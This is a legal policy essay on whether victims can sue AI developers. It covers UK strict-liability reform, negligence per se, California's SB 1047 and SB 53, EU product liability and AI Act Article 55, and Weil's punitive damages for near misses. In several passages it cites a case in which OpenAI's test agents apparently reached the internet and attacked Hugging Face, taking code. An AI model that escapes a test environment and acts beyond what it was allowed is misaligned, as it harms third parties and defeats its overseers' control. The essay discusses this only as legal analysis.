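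Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk specialist who reviewed safety law for the government in 2011, recommended that ministers add "reasonably practicable" to strict duties where possible, or stop people suing over them. The government went much further. Section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* removed the right to sue for breach of any health and safety regulation unless ministers specifically restored it. Grubb reports in *Civil war?* that the House of Lords voted against the change in March 2013 but gave way in April.

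The government thought it unfair to make careful employers pay damages. It also wanted to weaken the belief that Britain had a "compensation culture", because it blamed that belief for pushing businesses to do more than the law required. According to the official impact assessment, the Health and Safety Executive's *Strict Liability in Health and Safety at Work Legislation* (2012), a single change to section 47 was simpler than amending potentially more than 200 sets of regulations.

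The evidence for the reform was thin. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) conceded that earlier reviews had found no clear evidence of a compensation culture, and government lawyers thought that few claims relied on strict liability alone. The HSE could not show that strict liability made businesses more cautious than the general threat of being sued already did. It did not quantify the costs or benefits, and it planned no review.

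In the progress report *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, Löfstedt (2013) called the change "more far-reaching than I anticipated" and asked the government to monitor it. It helped careless employers as well as careful ones, because the burden of proof also moved from employers to injured workers.

### What happened to claims and injuries

A government unit that recovers benefits from compensation payments records how many people claim against their employers. The table uses the unit's figures, as reported in Personnel Today's *Workplace injury and disease settlements halve in a decade* and Weightmans' *What can we learn about trends in personal injury claims*. The 2013/14 figure is an estimate based on percentages in Mondaq's *CRU claims data stagnant levels rule out post covid bounce back*.

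| Year | Claims against employers |
|---|---|
| 2011/12 | 87,655 |
| 2013/14 | About 104,000 |
| 2016/17 | 73,355 |
| 2018/19 | 89,461 |
| 2019/20 | 79,027 |
| 2020/21 | 45,687 |
| 2025/26 | 46,791 |

Claims have fallen by more than half since the year the reform took effect, but the timing makes it hard to attribute most of the drop to the reform. Claims were still high five years later, and they fell most steeply during the pandemic. Parliament also cut legal aid and lawyers' income from injury cases at about the time of the reform. A critic quoted in the campaigning magazine Hazards calls these changes, taken together, "back door deregulation".

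Weightmans' *The future of Employer's Liability in the UK* points out that workplace deaths stayed steady up to 2024, despite warnings that safety would suffer. This is some reassurance, but deaths are a poor measure of strains, deafness and other common injuries, and Weightmans is a law firm that defends employers against injury claims. Inspectors could also still prosecute employers who broke the regulations. Britain's experience therefore doesn't settle whether private claims made workplaces safer.

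Bentley (2023), in *Employers’ liability and Schrödinger’s cat*, reviews four High Court cases and concludes that under current law, breaching a regulation can help to show negligence but doesn't automatically establish it. In *Lewin v Gray* (2023), a builder suffered catastrophic injuries while fitting gutters to a barn with a fragile roof. The farmer who hired him admitted not obtaining the construction plan that the regulations required. The builder still lost, because negligence law did not require the farmer to demand such a plan from a man with far more experience.

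Bentley thinks familiar safety duties are more likely to count in a negligence claim than new, very specific ones. Most AI duties are new, and many concern documents. If a British court applied this approach to an AI developer that published its framework late, the breach would probably do little to prove that the developer had been careless with its model.

### Negligence per se

American courts often give more weight to the violation of a statute. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied this doctrine to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the lights the law required. California presumes that a violation was negligent, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it acted as a careful person trying to obey the law would have.

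A private lawsuit for breach of a statutory duty can succeed only if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. In the classic English case, *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claimant lost because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading, not to protect animals from storms.

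Negligence per se is most useful when a statute requires specific conduct. If a statute only requires reasonable care, the jury still has to decide what a careful developer would have done, so SB 1047's main duty would have added little to a negligence claim. A rule requiring developers to stop a test within ten minutes of an escape alert would give the jury a definite standard.

Compliance with a statute is likewise only evidence of care, so a developer that follows SB 53 perfectly can still be negligent.

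American workers can't sue under the Occupational Safety and Health Act itself, though many courts let juries consider breaches of OSHA standards as evidence of negligence. Most injured workers instead get workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault but usually bars them from suing their employer. British employers must carry insurance against injured workers' claims. Neither system covers a stranger on another continent who is harmed by an AI model, so that person may need a private right to sue more than a worker does.

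### Private suits under the AI statutes

SB 1047 would have let only California's Attorney General sue over breaches of its safety duties. Under the version the Legislature passed, the Attorney General could have sought damages, including punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version provided damages for "persons aggrieved" and called for model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured individuals. The final damages clause did not specify who would receive the money. But the bill preserved existing legal remedies, so victims could still have sued for negligence.

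Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. The Act gives victims no right to damages, although employees can sue over retaliation. New York's RAISE Act doesn't create a private right of action either, and its first version ruled one out explicitly.

A victim in California might still use SB 53 indirectly. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, and the victim could argue that the violation creates a presumption of negligence. But the framework duty concerns only catastrophic risks, so it seems not to cover the code that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face, just as the statute in *Gorris* did not cover the drowned sheep. Victims of a catastrophe would have a better argument, but the developer might be unable to pay them all.

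Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can also use the state's Unfair Competition Law to challenge unlawful business practices, sometimes even when the statute the company broke gives them no right to sue. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies relied on this law. Under it, private plaintiffs can obtain court orders and get their money back, but they cannot recover damages for an injury.

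### A framework as evidence of negligence

A victim suing for ordinary negligence can show a jury the developer's framework without relying on SB 53. If the framework required staff to stop a test after an agent reached the internet, that requirement would be good evidence that the developer foresaw the danger and considered the precaution practical.

A developer's breach of its own safety framework would only be evidence of negligence, because courts don't usually treat every breach of a company's own rules as negligent. The victim can also compare the developer's framework with those of its rivals. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework, which gives victims evidence of industry practice that they would otherwise struggle to get.

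A customer who relied on a specific safety promise when choosing a model might have a stronger claim. Hugging Face would have difficulty arguing that it relied on such a promise, because it was a bystander to OpenAI's tests.

A victim who lost only money may be unable to recover it, even if the defendant was clearly careless. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Many losses from an AI cyberattack would be similar, such as a shop's missed sales while its payment provider was offline. To let the shop recover those losses, a legislature would probably need to create a new right to sue.

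### Defective software in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

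The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products no matter how careful they were. Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. If an AI model is built into another company's app, the model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

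The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

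If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules address the developer's much greater knowledge of its model than the victim's. But they cover only individuals' claims for death, injury, damage to private property, or loss of data not used professionally. Hugging Face could not claim under them, and neither could someone harmed by a model that its developer never placed on the market. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence.

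### Article 55 in national courts

The AI Act doesn't settle whether someone harmed by a breach of Article 55 can sue for damages. A victim might use a breach to support a claim under the Product Liability Directive by arguing that the article is a mandatory safety requirement. A provider could reply that Article 55 governs how companies manage risk and doesn't specify how safe a product must be.

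The best authority for private enforcement is *Muñoz* (C-253/00, 2002). Muñoz complained to British inspectors that competitors were selling grapes under names that broke EU labelling rules, but the inspectors took no action. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a trader must be able to enforce those rules against a competitor in a civil court, because private lawsuits would make the rules more effective.

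A rival AI provider could rely on *Muñoz* to seek an order under Article 55. Its case would be harder than the grape trader's, because a court can easily check a label, but Article 55 doesn't define how much mitigation is enough.

*Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017) is less helpful to victims. A German woman received breast implants that a French company had made from industrial silicone. She sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the company's quality system. The Court of Justice accepted that the EU rules on medical devices were meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless certifier had to compensate them.

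A claim for compensation under Article 55 would therefore probably depend on where the victim sued. German law, for example, allows damages for breach of a statute intended to protect individuals. A provider would argue that Article 55 protects society as a whole, since it deals with large-scale risks. The victim could cite a 2023 ruling against Mercedes-Benz, in which the Court of Justice held that EU rules on vehicle emissions also protect individual car buyers. That ruling makes the claim plausible but not certain to succeed.

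### The case for private suits

Lawsuits can expose dangers that regulators have missed. In 1999 Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer, sued the chemical company DuPont after his cattle died near one of its landfills. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, used discovery to obtain internal documents about a chemical called PFOA and sent evidence to the federal Environmental Protection Agency. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the agency's claims that the company had withheld information about the chemical's risks.

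Private suits also provide a check on an enforcer that won't act, as in *Muñoz*. The US Clean Water Act offers a useful compromise by letting citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing the case in court. Any penalties go to the government. An AI law could allow private suits on the same terms if a regulator ignored a serious breach.

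### The case against private suits

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Insurers told the Löfstedt review that for claims under £5,000, they paid an average of 93 pence in legal costs for every £1 of compensation. The Health and Safety Executive reported complaints that employers produced long risk assessments mainly to defend themselves in court.

The threat of liability can even drive useful products off the market. After a wave of lawsuits in the early 1980s, several American companies stopped making childhood vaccines. In 1986, Congress responded by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. Frontier developers earn far more than vaccine makers did, so they are less likely to leave the market, but they might withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

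If anyone could sue for breach of a general duty, juries in different states might also reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard, whereas a single regulator can at least publish one interpretation of the duty.

Private suits may also make incident reports less candid. California exempts these reports from public records requests, but that doesn't by itself stop a victim's lawyer from demanding the developer's own copy. American aviation law reduces a similar problem by barring the use of federal accident investigators' reports in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still use the underlying facts. An AI law could protect incident reports in the same way without hiding the test logs.

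Britain's original division in section 47 handles most of these objections well. Victims could sue over breaches of specific rules, such as a duty to keep test logs or stop an escaped agent, while public authorities enforced the general duty. Developers would know what could get them sued, and victims could still sue in negligence over everything else.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

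Law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), wants private lawsuits to play a much larger role in reducing AI risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current American law fails because victims have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages.

Weil's main concern in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it and perhaps no court would survive to hear the case. He proposes charging developers for this risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. When a model causes harm that a court can compensate, and the same failure could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophic risk as well as the actual harm.

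In a simplified version of the idea, r is the chance that a developer's conduct causes a catastrophe, H is the loss if it does, and s is the chance that the conduct causes a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. The punitive damages, D, should then be

D = (r × H) / s.

Suppose r is 1 in 100,000, H is $10 trillion and s is 1 in 50. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, so D is $5 billion. The developer has a 1 in 50 chance of paying that amount, so its expected payment is $100 million, and it has a reason to spend up to that much to remove the risk.

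By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), Weil was proposing to combine these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance is essential to the plan because a developer that can't pay $5 billion won't be deterred by a larger award.

The weakest part of the formula is r. If experts' estimates of r range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the damages range from $500 million to $50 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing a figure within that range.

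The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of harm, Weil's formula would require 500 times the compensation. The Court had upheld a similar ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it prohibited punitive damages that punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, which would include most victims of an AI catastrophe.

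Readers of Weil's post raised the problem that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* discussion suggests giving heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked, so that a developer pays most when preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible in principle, but the court would also have to estimate how closely the risks are linked.

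In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that his approach has trouble with dangers that come without smaller accidents as a warning. It also can't make a company pay when its progress pushes rivals to take more risks. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

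He is right about the problem, but his solution would make near misses extremely expensive for developers that disclose them. OpenAI might have published much less about the Hugging Face attack if doing so had exposed it to billions of dollars in damages. A fine for running an unreasonable risk would also make developers pay before a catastrophe, and it wouldn't require a smaller accident first.

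### Suing before anyone is hurt

People normally can't win damages for negligence unless they have suffered harm. In *Johnston v NEI International Combustion* (2007), British workers had developed small scars on the lining of their lungs after their employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. The scars showed that they had been exposed but caused no symptoms. The House of Lords ruled that none of the scars, the risk of future disease or the workers' anxiety about it entitled them to compensation. An inspector could have prosecuted an employer for the same kind of exposure before anyone became ill.

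American federal courts apply a similar limit. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court let only those 1,853 claim damages for the false reports, because the risk of future disclosure was not enough for the others to do so.

Courts can sometimes order a company to stop dangerous conduct before it causes harm, but whoever asks for the order needs to know about the danger and show a sufficient personal interest. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026, Hugging Face had no reason to think it would be their target. Even after the attack, it initially didn't know whose agents were responsible.

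European consumer groups have a better chance of acting early. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations enforce the AI Act, and they can seek an order without proving that any consumer has suffered a loss. This could help with a chatbot that people already use, but it would be much harder to use against a secret test of an unreleased model, which may fall outside the Act and which a consumer group would probably never hear about.
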